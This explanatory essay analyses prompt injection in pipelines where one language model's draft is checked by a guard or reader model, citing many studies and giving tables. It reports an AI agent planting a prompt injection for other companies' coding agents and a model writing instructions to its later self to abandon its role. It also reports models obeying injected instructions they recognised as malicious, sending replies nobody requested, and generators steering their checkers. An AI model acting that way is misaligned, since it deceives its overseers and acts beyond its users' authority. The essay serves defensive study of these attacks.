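# Guard models and injected instructions in generator-reader pipelines

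## The pipeline, the attack and the terms of the question

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many applications chain two of them, a *generator* that writes text and a *reader* that checks it, summarises it, answers a question from it or acts on it. A *guard model* is a reader that only judges whether text is acceptable, usually by giving a label or a score. Developers build such chains partly for safety, since a reader that works properly should catch an unreliable generator's mistakes. But the text a reader receives can contain instructions. *Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction, even though the model's operator did not give it. If a generator's output can contain such text, it is unclear how much protection the reader provides.

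### An example pipeline and where it comes from

Suppose a travel company answers customers' questions online. When a customer asks a question, a search component fetches several web pages. An *unaligned* model, one without training to refuse harmful requests, drafts an answer from the question and the pages. It may be a base model straight from its initial training, or a model whose refusal training somebody has removed. An *aligned* model then reads the draft. Its developer has trained it to follow legitimate instructions from the developer and the user, and to refuse harmful ones. This reader can forward the draft to the customer, hold it back, or act on it, for instance by changing a booking through a software tool that only the reader can call.

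The oldest part of this design is the split between finding text and reading it. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) built a Document Retriever that picked five articles out of more than five million. Their Document Reader then scored possible start and end points within those articles and returned the best short span as the answer. A hostile article could have made the reader return a wrong span, but it could hardly have given the reader a different task, because the reader could only copy spans.

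Later readers write free text, which removes that limit. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to Facebook's AI researchers in 2020. A RAG system cuts documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector. It finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's, reranks them, and puts the best few into one prompt with the question. The RAG literature calls the model that receives this prompt the generator. The drafting model in the travel example is in the same position, so hostile pages reach it before anything reaches the reader.

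Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, replaced the search step with a language model that writes a background document, which a reader then uses to answer. For a question *q*, candidate documents *d*ᵢ and an answer *a*, they write

p(a | q) = Σᵢ p(a | dᵢ, q) · p(dᵢ | q)

and approximate the sum with a single likely document. With the same model, InstructGPT, in both roles, exact-match accuracy on the WebQ question set rose from 18.6 when the model answered directly to 24.6 when it wrote a document first. The reader's term, p(a | dᵢ, q), conditions on the document and the question alike. It has no variable for how far the reader should trust the document, which is reasonable for trivia questions and less so for a booking system.

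The other ancestor is moderation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used a language model to classify both the user's prompts to a chat model and the chat model's responses against a list of risks. Correction systems also rewrite the answer. *Aligner* (2024) places a separate correcting model after an upstream one, which suits developers who cannot retrain the upstream model, and *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects sentence by sentence. There is also precedent for putting an unaligned model first. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which unaligned models answer benchmark prompts and five aligned models correct the answers. All these designs treat the upstream text as material to judge or improve, whereas injected instructions are written to steer the model doing the judging.

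### Prompt injection and the single stream of tokens

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the hostile instruction into the application. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) dates this form to September 2022. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction into material that the system will read while serving somebody else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced this concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They showed, for example, that invisible instructions on a web page could affect the Bing chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. The attacker needs access only to something the application retrieves, not to the application itself. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the defining feature is that the embedded instruction influences the system although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it.

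*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example in which an employer's system asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses and attaches the candidate's CV. Only the request is trusted. If the CV contains an instruction to declare this candidate the best fit, the model may follow it.

The model can make this mistake because the request and the CV reach it in the same form. The application joins its own instructions, the user's question and the outside material into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the probability of the next token from everything before it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which attackers supply data that a database executes as a command. A database engine processes commands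 and data differently, so a programmer can use a parameterised query, which guarantees that the engine never interprets the supplied value as a command. Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight, but neither method provides an equivalent guarantee. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be. This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't establish how often a given attack succeeds against a given model.

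### Who writes the hostile text

Hostile text can reach the reader in the travel example from an outsider, from the customer, or from the generator itself.

An outsider plants text in a web page that the search component later fetches. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common such text is. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, validated the matches, and found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages belonging to 285 hosts. Two further data sources brought the total to 15,387. Such text is rare, since the crawl covered 24.8 million hosts, though a search for known phrases will miss any injection with unusual wording. Roughly 80% of the instructions in the crawl came from the sites' own operators, and many served to protect content or detect bots. Some planted instructions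 are therefore not attacks in the ordinary sense, but none of them came from the travel company.

Criminals also use injected instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported in October 2026 on a campaign that the security firm Barracuda had analysed. One email contained both a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

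The customer can also be the attacker, by asking the generator for a draft that contains text meant for the reader. This is direct injection against the generator, though it may not count as injection at all, since an unaligned model has no training to refuse the request. It is indirect injection against the reader, because the text arrives inside material the reader is supposed to check. The customer has some authority, so a reader that ignored everything the customer wanted would be useless. But if the reader treats every request in the draft as the customer's own, an attacker can lead it well beyond what the company permits.

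The generator may produce text aimed at the reader without an outside attacker. Somebody may have trained it to do so, or a base model might do it by imitation, since web text of the kind it learned from contains instructions addressed to language models. AI oversight researchers worry most about a model that writes to influence its checker in pursuit of its own aims. In a related case, which *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) summarises from work by Lee and Tiwari, an injected prompt copies itself from one model to the next, so the upstream model passes on hostile text it did not originate. A reader that sees only the draft may be unable to tell these cases apart.

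Which defences work depends on where the text comes from. Cleaning the retrieved pages gives some protection against the outsider who plants text on a web page, but none against the other two. The outsider also writes without seeing the customer's question, whereas the generator receives every question and can tailor its text to each.

### Passing harm and being diverted

A reader can fail by letting harmful content through, for example by approving and forwarding a draft that contains a fraudulent link or dangerous advice. This can happen without any instruction in the text, as when a retrieved page states a falsehood and the generator repeats it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that injection detection and model alignment work on text after it has been retrieved, and that neither by itself prevents an attacker from poisoning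 the collection.

A reader can also be diverted from the task its operator set to a different one. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce harmful output it would normally refuse to produce, because an injected task need not involve harmful content. For example, a draft that gets the reader to cancel a booking may contain nothing that a content filter would flag. According to *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025), alignment tests mainly measure whether outputs are safe or toxic, and much less whether the model keeps to its original task under hostile instructions.

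The failures can coincide, as when a hostile draft diverts a guard model into labelling it safe. They can also occur separately, which matters for a checker. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages with planted instructions. In six of those trials, the model explicitly identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found the reverse in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They gave 4,300 emails containing injections to Llama-3.3-70B and to SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama further trained to resist injection, and asked each model to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email that the attackers wanted, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. A reader that ignores hostile text without reporting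 it has resisted diversion, but it has still failed if its job was to report such text.

### Why alignment does not settle whose instructions count

Refusal training may stop an aligned reader from carrying out an injected task that is plainly harmful. But alignment in this sense concerns what a model is willing to do, and most of what an attacker might want from the travel company's reader is ordinary work that the model ought to be willing to do. For example, the reader should change a booking at the customer's request, but not because a web page contains an instruction to do so.

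Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, put this formally. Harmful content is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can in principle learn to recognise it from the output alone. Judging an action *a* requires knowing what authority the user has granted, *A*, and whether the action carries out the user's intent or an instruction from an untrusted source. The action oversteps when the authority it exercises, auth(*a*), is not contained in *A*. For example, a command to delete a user's account contains no harmful words, and whether it is acceptable depends on facts outside the command. Li and Zhao cite an earlier experiment as evidence that refusal training can even backfire. In that experiment, a model trained against injection deleted accounts on embedded requests 78% of the time, while the untrained base model refused.

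They conclude that training cannot install this kind of safety because the text the model sees does not show what authority was granted. The argument does not support so strong a conclusion, since the user's request is often in the input and shows fairly well what the user has allowed. The experiments of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest, more modestly, that models use this information badly even when they have it. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails to an assistant that could send replies. One email in each pair claimed that the reply was already authorised, and the other said only that a reply would be fine. The user either asked only for a summary, in which case the assistant should have sent nothing, or asked it to reply.

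| Share of cases in which the model sent a reply | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, email claiming authority | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of authority made only a small difference. Both models often sent a reply nobody had asked for, which was the larger problem. The system prompt allowed the assistant to act on verifiable organisational policy, which leaves some room for doubt about the emails that cited a policy but hardly justifies the rates of unrequested replies for neutral ones. Both models derive from the same open Llama model, so the exact figures should not be applied to other reader models.

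Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also object to the usual description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. In one of their examples, an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should act only if the approval is real. A reader that ignored all such statements would reject honest claims as well as fraudulent ones.

### Four measures

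As an example with invented counts, suppose the travel company tests its reader on 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain an attack and 900 are harmless. The pipeline blocks every draft the reader flags.

| Drafts | Total | Flagged | Passed | Result among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 80 | 20 | 12 achieved the attacker's aim |
| Harmless | 900 | 45 | 855 | 810 led to a correctly completed task |

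The *false negative rate* is the share of hostile drafts that the reader passes as safe, here 20% (20 of 100). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless drafts that it flags, here 5% (45 of 900). The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wanted, here 12% (12 of 100). *Task utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes correctly, here 90% (810 of 900).

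The attack success rate is lower than the false negative rate here because eight hostile drafts got past the check without having their intended effect. If the attacker had wanted only to get the text in front of the customer, the two rates would be equal. If the reader could call its tools before giving a verdict, an attack might succeed even on a draft that the reader then flagged.

None of these figures means much without the others. A reader that flags everything has a false negative rate of zero but completes no tasks. The problem is less obvious in the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, where models followed planted instructions in 3.9% of trials when they received a page as plain text and in only 0.2% when they received the raw server response. Much of that apparent safety came from failed trials, since the raw responses were too long for some models and 25.8% of those trials ended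 in an error.

None of the four measures covers what Li and Zhao call restraint. A reader may complete the customer's task and resist every attack but still use more authority than the task required, for instance by opening all of a customer's bookings to change one.

The proportion of hostile drafts also affects what share of flags are false alarms. If one draft in a thousand were hostile instead of one in ten, and the reader's error rates stayed the same, the reader would correctly flag 80 of 100,000 drafts and wrongly flag 4,995, so more than 98% of the flagged drafts would be harmless.

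## How an instruction passes from one model to the next

Suppose the owner of a hotel website hides an instruction on a page, telling any AI system that reads it to move the customer's booking to that hotel. Only the reader in the travel company's pipeline can change bookings, so the instruction can work only if it reaches the reader through the generator's draft. That takes four steps, and the instruction can fail at any of them.

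### The four steps

The instruction first has to enter the generator's input. The search component must fetch the page and keep the chunk that contains the instruction. If the model fetches its own material, it must also keep going until it reaches the instruction. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a run that ended before that point. The researchers asked an agent (a model that calls software tools over several turns) which meetings the user had that week, and placed an injection in the output of a contact lookup. The agent answered from the calendar alone and never looked up a contact. When the injection was in the calendar's output, the same question led the agent to email the attacker's address as its next step.

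The generator then writes a draft, in which it may copy the passage, quote it as something the page contains, paraphrase it, reduce it to a line in a summary, or leave it out. The instruction can influence the reader even if its wording changes, as long as enough of its content remains. The generator might also obey the instruction and recommend the hotel in its own words, in which case the draft would serve the hotel owner's aim without containing any of the owner's text.

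Next, the instruction has to reach the reader's input. It almost certainly will if the pipeline passes on the whole draft. It is less likely to if software trims the draft, strips hidden formatting or forwards only a few fixed fields.

Finally, the reader has to follow the instruction, which means it must treat the text as a request it should carry out and have permission to do so. For a guard model, following the instruction means changing its verdict.

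Write *E* for entering the generator's input, *S* for surviving generation, *R* for reaching the reader and *O* for the reader obeying. The end-to-end rate is then

P(success) = P(E) · P(S | E) · P(R | E, S) · P(O | E, S, R)

With invented values of 10%, 40%, 90% and 25%, the product is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.009, or nine successes per thousand customer questions.

The conditions in this formula are easy to overlook. The last factor is the reader's obedience to the text that actually arrives, which may look quite different from what the hotel owner wrote. The invented figures of 40% and 25% could come from the following mixture:

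| What the generator does with the instruction | Share of drafts | Reader obeys if it receives this | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it word for word | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Paraphrases it | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Reduces it to a line in a summary | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Leaves it out | 60% | – | 0% |

The instruction survives in 40% of drafts. If every draft reached the reader, it would obey in 10% of all drafts, or 25% of those where the instruction survives. A developer who tested the reader only on raw web text would measure a 40% obedience rate and overestimate the risk. If the reader obeyed reworded instructions more often than the originals, the same test would underestimate it. Because rewording can change how often the reader obeys, multiplying a survival rate from one study by an obedience rate from another is unreliable.

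*The Promptware Kill Chain* applies a similar stage-by-stage method to known incidents and finds that attacks have covered more stages over time. The 2023 attack on Bing Chat covered three stages, while a later attack, AgentFlayer, covered five, including a move from one part of a pipeline to another.

### The case for a separate reader

In *Bergeron*, Pisano, Yao and colleagues (2023) made an early case for a second model. They argued that alignment training was expensive and still left models open to attack, so they added a secondary model as a "conscience". It criticised unsafe prompts before the primary model read them and corrected unsafe responses before they went out. They expected some attackers to target the secondary model, so they let a small model rephrase the text before the secondary model read it, to disrupt any carefully tuned wording.

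One advantage of separation is that nothing the generator writes can change the reader's weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model. If somebody has removed the generator's refusal training, the reader still has its own and may well stop a draft that contains dangerous advice. But prompt injection works without changing weights. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested assistants built on four ordinary models with unchanged weights. With one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uninfected assistants that read a file containing the attacker's goal always adopted it.

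The reader also need not share the generator's context. It can do its job without seeing the retrieved pages or the generator's working notes, which keeps hostile text there from reaching it directly. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* describes a Google design of this kind, in which a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks an agent's plan against the user's intent without exposure to third-party content. However, the agent that wrote the plan may have read a hostile page, so a plan in free text could still carry something from it. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had separate contexts too. Each belonged to a different user, had a private memory and could not contact the others, but the attack still spread through the reports, notes and other files that the users exchanged.

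The two models can also have different permissions, which is the strongest argument because it does not depend on either model's judgement. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an AI agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so it limits what the worker can give away. The travel company could similarly limit the reader to changes that the customer has confirmed on a separate screen. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on assistants sending files to an outside service, which strict controls on outgoing connections would prevent regardless of how the assistants interpreted the instructions.

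Permissions limit the damage a model can do if it obeys an injected instruction, but they do not make it less likely to obey. In the travel example they are also poorly placed, because the model that reads the draft is the one that can change bookings. An instruction on a hostile page has to get past two models instead of one, which adds some protection, but nothing else blocks it after the second.

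### The draft as an attack channel

The argument against separation is that the reader has to see the draft in order to check it. The pipeline can withhold the web pages, the conversation and the generator's notes, but an attacker who can influence the draft can still reach the reader through it.

Developers often leave this route unguarded. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0*, agents typically trust messages from other agents, and their systems do not filter those messages. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured a 31% success rate for injections sent in messages between agents. Better filters on the system's inputs would not have stopped these attacks, because such filters never inspect messages between agents. In the same tests, injections through the response of an external software service succeeded more often, at 44%.

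The draft may also conceal where an instruction came from. A reader can at least identify a web page as such, but a draft comes from its own company's generator and is written in the usual style. Experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, as summarised by the software developer Willison (2026), suggest that models give more weight to how a passage is written than to the tags that mark whose text it is. If that holds for readers in general, a generator that rewrites a hostile passage as ordinary company prose could make it more persuasive. None of these sources tests that possibility directly.

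### How well instructions survive rewriting

The generator's rewriting also favours separation, because a careless summary may destroy an attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that assistants summarise, paraphrase or omit parts of an attack when they store it in memory and again when they write the next file. An attack that relies on the assistants alone therefore degrades at every transfer. In the main experiments, infected assistants sent each new file to the attacker's external service, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack. Even with this help, they passed on the attacker's goal in only 69% of the files they wrote, and the instruction word for word in 55%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 were about half as high.

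In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how content changes when agents reword it themselves. They gave one agent a text promoting an ideology and encouraging its spread, let that agent talk to a second, wiped the conversation, and let the second talk to a third, for up to ten transfers. Many texts changed along the way. One that began by promoting American dominance ended as concern for the Linux infrastructure the agents ran on. Some texts spread no more slowly as their ideology faded, so the agents kept passing on content that no longer served its original purpose.

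The hotel owner would gain nothing from a message like that. But the owner's aim is much simpler than preserving an ideology through ten transfers. The draft has to carry only a hotel's name and a reason to switch, and only once. Attackers can also guard against rewording. While improving their texts by automated trial and error, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that telling agents to copy the text exactly reduced the drift.

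Copying has been demonstrated in at least one commercial product, Microsoft's writing assistant Copilot for Word. Willison's notes describe the attack, in which Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document that a user might give Copilot as source material. Copilot could follow the instructions while drafting and also copy them into the new document, which then carried the attack even without the original. The notes give no success rate. Microsoft had 144 days before publication to work on a fix but had not found one that covered every attack of this type.

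Rewording matters less when the reader treats the text's location as authoritative. *GitInject* (2026) tested this with a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reviewed proposed software changes. Another model wrote ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, and the researchers put them either in a configuration file, where the agent looks for its instructions, or in the description of the proposed change. The attacks succeeded in all 20 runs with a paraphrase in the configuration file and failed in all 20 with one in the description, the same results as with the original wordings. The test covered a single workflow with one run per paraphrase, and the paraphrasing model was told to keep the attack's goal, which an ordinary generator has no reason to do.

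If the travel company's pipeline places the draft where the reader normally receives instructions, the generator's rewording will probably give little protection. Deliberately rewording the text before it reaches the reader is also unreliable. In a stress test in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), this cut average attack success by 16.3 percentage points but raised it for two models.

### Spread between agents

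In a system with many agents, each agent reads what another wrote and then writes something itself, so the step from generator to reader repeats. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists two demonstrations from 2024: Lee and Tiwari's self-copying prompt, and Agent Smith, in which adversarial images spread a jailbreak from agent to agent. The 2026 studies use more realistic tasks and measure where the spread stops.

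*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated 36 workplaces and social settings with 3 to 12 people each. Every person had an assistant, which read and wrote files only when that person asked. The researchers planted the attack in one file and ran each simulation twice per model. The attacker's goals ranged from making an assistant believe something false about the user's favourite soft drink to making it repeatedly run software the attacker chose. In the table, the first assistant in a chain picked up the goal from the planted file, the second from a file the first wrote, and so on.

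| Model | Share of assistants that adopted the goal | Adoption when an uninfected assistant read an infected file | Runs that reached a first assistant | Runs that reached a second | Runs that reached a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

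Adoption here means that the assistant stored the goal in its memory. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants also sent files to the attacker's service. Most of the attack's failures came before the last of the four steps. Depending on the model, only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants read carried the goal, but an assistant that read such a file usually adopted it. Readers like these are the weakest part of the defence, so a developer could not safely rely on them to ignore hostile text.

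These rates come from heavily optimised attacks. An AI agent under human supervision rewrote the text separately for each model, and it needed 4,002 test jobs to find a version that spread through GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant. Luna had looked about as resistant at a comparable stage of its search, so the researchers do not conclude that Grok is immune.

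Papadopoulos and colleagues report more reassuring results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely in their chains, and when they planted the self-spreading text in it as the first agent, it deleted the text from its own instructions and warned its partner. Capability alone did not explain the resistance, because GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning to an agent's instructions about ideas that try to spread themselves gave nearly total protection, even against texts optimised to overcome it. On a simulated social network, the attacks mostly failed, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages. They also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

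The two studies are hard to compare directly. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked agents to adopt and promote an idea openly, a request that a warning can describe in advance. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the text was in a file that the user had asked the assistant to read, and the assistants had no such warning. The travel company's reader is closer to the second case, though the company could easily add a warning.

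Removing the source does not necessarily end an attack. In one of the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections in that run traced back to it. *INFA-Guard* (2026) found that a system of agents could still fail after a defence had detected and repaired the original attackers, because agents that had started out benign kept spreading the attack. If the travel company reuses stored drafts, it would have to clean those out as well as block the hotel's page.

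Injected instructions can also spread without disturbing the work the user asked for. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) searched for multi-step attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, in which hostile text passed through files, memory and work delegated to other agents before the agent took a harmful action. The search found a working attack for 505 of the 837 candidates it tried against Claude Code, and 502 of those attacks took several steps and left the legitimate task intact. For Codex, it found a working attack for 765 of 1,016 candidates, and 757 of those attacks met the same two conditions. These figures describe the yield of a search, not an attack success rate, but they do suggest that a reader cannot assume a draft is clean because it is well executed.

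### A generator that intends to mislead the reader

The hotel owner writes one text for every visitor and has no control over what the generator does with it. A generator trying to influence the reader starts at the second step and controls what text reaches the reader. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded whether the sender or the receiver caused each failed transfer. Their first agent, whose only instructions were the text to spread, is a rough stand-in for a generator with its own aim. The last column below is calculated from the others.

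| Sender | Sender did not pass it on | Receiver resisted | Receiver adopted it | Adoption among receivers that got the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, seeded by the researchers | 1% | 38% | 61% | 62% |
| Later agent, text in its instructions | 23% | 22% | 55% | 71% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 68% | 14% | 17% | 55% |

The seeded agent almost always delivered the message, but it was no more persuasive than the later agents that carried it. It may have delivered the message more reliably partly because it had no other work, while later agents were often distracted by leftover tasks.

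In the travel company example, which uses invented numbers, suppose the instruction starts with the generator, survives 99% of the time and reaches the reader 90% of the time. Suppose also that the generator uses the form the reader obeys most often, in 40% of cases. The end-to-end rate is then 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 36%, compared with 0.9% for the hotel owner. An aligned generator might refuse to cooperate, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when seeded, but an unaligned one may not.

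The generator can fit its text to each customer's question, and if it learns which drafts the reader rejected, it can adjust the next one. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a model produced the attacks in roughly this way, revising its text after each failure. But that model had thousands of attempts and could inspect the target's memory, which a generator in ordinary use could not.

There is some evidence, though not much, that models do this unprompted. Willison's notes include an OpenAI report on a model in training that had to summarise its own work before continuing from the summary. The model added instructions to the summary for its later self to disregard its usual role. OpenAI saw no change in behaviour afterwards, a later summary left the instructions out, and such cases were extremely rare. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing agents on hacking challenges, with the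 developers' safety classifiers switched off. To help solve its challenge, one agent planted a prompt injection for other companies' coding agents, but the attempt failed.

A generator can also mislead the reader without giving it any instruction. It might leave the cancellation fee out of a draft, so that the reader approves a booking change the customer would not have wanted. The four steps do not describe this failure, because the reader has not followed an instruction. The retrieved page may state the fee, but a reader that never receives the page cannot detect the omission. Keeping the page from the reader protects the reader from any instructions the hotel owner put there, but it also makes the reader more dependent on the generator to report the page accurately and completely.

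## How guard models are built

What a guard model can detect depends on which texts its developer gives it. In the travel company's pipeline, the generator receives the customer's question *x* and writes a draft *y*. An *input guard* computes a score g(*x*) before the generator runs, and an *output guard* computes g(*x*, *y*) afterward. Software then blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold.

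### Input guards and output guards

An input guard can stop a hostile question before the generator processes it or calls a tool. But its score is the same whether the generator then writes an honest draft or a fraudulent one. It also does not check the retrieved pages unless the developer runs each one through the guard in place of *x*.

An output guard checks the generator's actual words, wherever they came from, and can use the question to interpret them. For example, the draft reply "Yes, you can leave it in the car all afternoon" is harmless if the customer asked about a suitcase but dangerous if the customer asked about a dog. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), output guards can check an agent's tool calls as well as its replies. Checking only the reply is too late if the generator has already acted.

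In their tests of Bergeron, Pisano and colleagues found that checking responses as well as prompts caught an extra 25% of attacks. A guard that does well on prompts may do badly on responses, and vice versa. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard from Ant Group and compares it with ten others using F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. One of the ten, AgentDoG1.5-FG, scored 84.8% on user queries but 56.3% on agents' responses. Another, Granite Guardian 4.1, scored 75.4% on queries and 91.3% on responses.

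Neither g(*x*) nor g(*x*, *y*) includes the pages the generator read, so neither guard could detect an omission such as the missing cancellation fee.

### Small classifiers

The simplest guards label a single string as benign or malicious. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes one such guard, Prompt Guard 2, which is part of an open-source set that Meta released for AI agents. It is a small encoder, a model that turns a whole text into a vector instead of continuing it. A final layer converts the vector into a probability that the text is malicious. The larger version has 86 million parameters and takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU, while the smaller has 22 million and takes 19 milliseconds. Hostile wording may lower the encoder's score but cannot give it a different task, because it does not generate text.

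The usefulness of such a score depends on how high the developer must set the threshold to avoid flagging too many harmless prompts. On Meta's private test of English jailbreak prompts, a random attack had a 98.7% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless prompt with the older Prompt Guard 1, and a 98% chance with the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. But when the developers set each threshold so that the model flagged 1% of harmless prompts, Prompt Guard 1 caught only 21.2% of attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%. A small group of harmless prompts with very high scores can cause such a low catch rate, because the threshold has to be above nearly all of them.

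The developers also narrowed the model's task. Prompt Guard 1 was designed to detect any text that would redirect a model, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the application or the user's intent. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions. If the hotel owner's hidden text reads like an ordinary booking request, it may contain nothing that Prompt Guard 2 was trained to detect.

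PIGuard, another small encoder, addresses a different source of false alarms. Detectors of this type tend to flag harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". PIGuard is trained to rely less on such words. It still classifies the string by itself, so it cannot use the user's request to decide whether an instruction belongs there.

### Legitimate instructions and the instruction hierarchy

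*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing detectors generally treat any instruction in the checked text as an attack. In its example, a writing assistant calls a grammar tool, which may reply with advice to use the active voice. This advice is an instruction, but it helps with the user's task, so a detector that flags it will block useful material. Travel pages are also full of instructions, such as to bring a passport or to book before Friday.

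DataSentinel is a detector that puts an instruction in front of the text, telling a specially trained model to output a secret key. DataSentinel treats a missing key as a sign that something in the text distracted the model, and flags the text. A legitimate instruction could also distract the model, so the detector could flag text that contains no injection.

AlignSentinel gives the detector both the text *x* to be checked and the higher-priority instruction *s* that governs the task. Priority follows the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's prompt, and the user's prompt above tool results. The detector assigns *x* to one of three classes. A *misaligned* instruction tries to override the task in *s*, an *aligned* instruction is consistent with it, and a *non-instruction* input contains no instruction.

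The detector doesn't read the two texts directly. It uses the attention values of a language model, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. A model with *L* layers and *H* attention heads per layer gives *L* · *H* such values for every pair of a token *i* in *x* and a token *j* in *s*. In the simpler of two versions, the detector averages these vectors over all pairs,

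z̄ = (1 / (|*x*| · |*s*|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

and a small neural network turns z̄ into probabilities for the three classes. The other version passes each zᵢⱼ through an encoder before averaging, which preserves more detail about individual pairs and generally worked better.

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a benchmark covering eight kinds of application, with ten agents in each. They trained on eight agents from each application and tested on the other two. The table gives the range across the eight applications, using attention values from Qwen3-8B. The DeBERTa classifier is a small encoder that they trained on the same data as AlignSentinel.

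| Detector | Tool results: false positive rate | Tool results: false negative rate | User prompts: false positive rate | User prompts: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 70–100% | 0–1% | 95–100% |
| DataSentinel | 0–48% | 0–31% | 18–66% | 31–73% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0–3% | 0–17% | 0–25% | 0–72% |
| AlignSentinel, encoding first | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |

DataSentinel's results fit the argument about false alarms, but Prompt Guard 2's do not. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost nothing, legitimate or hostile, presumably because the benchmark's attacks are mostly ordinary requests rather than jailbreak phrases. This result also limits how far Meta's figure of 97.5% can be applied to prompt injection in general.

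The DeBERTa classifier did fairly well on tool results without reading *s*, so much of the benefit there may come from including legitimate instructions in the training data. It was far less reliable on user prompts, which makes sense because the same request can be acceptable under one system prompt and forbidden under another. The third class seems to matter less than the second input. When Jia and colleagues trained the simpler version to separate only misaligned inputs from the rest, its error rates on tool results stayed at or below 4%.

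They also tried attacks optimised against the detector. The simpler version's false negative rate rose from zero to 5–8%, but the attacks succeeded against the target model in only 17–20% of cases, instead of 41–49%. The optimisation ran for only 50 steps per sample, so an attacker who used more steps might do better.

Injected instructions are harder to detect when they fit the task. Suppose the customer asks the travel company to find a better hotel and move the booking there. Hidden text telling the assistant to choose a particular hotel is consistent with that request, and a detector could reasonably classify it as aligned. The instruction is objectionable because the hotel owner has no authority over the choice, but comparing *x* and *s* may not reveal that.

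### Generative guards

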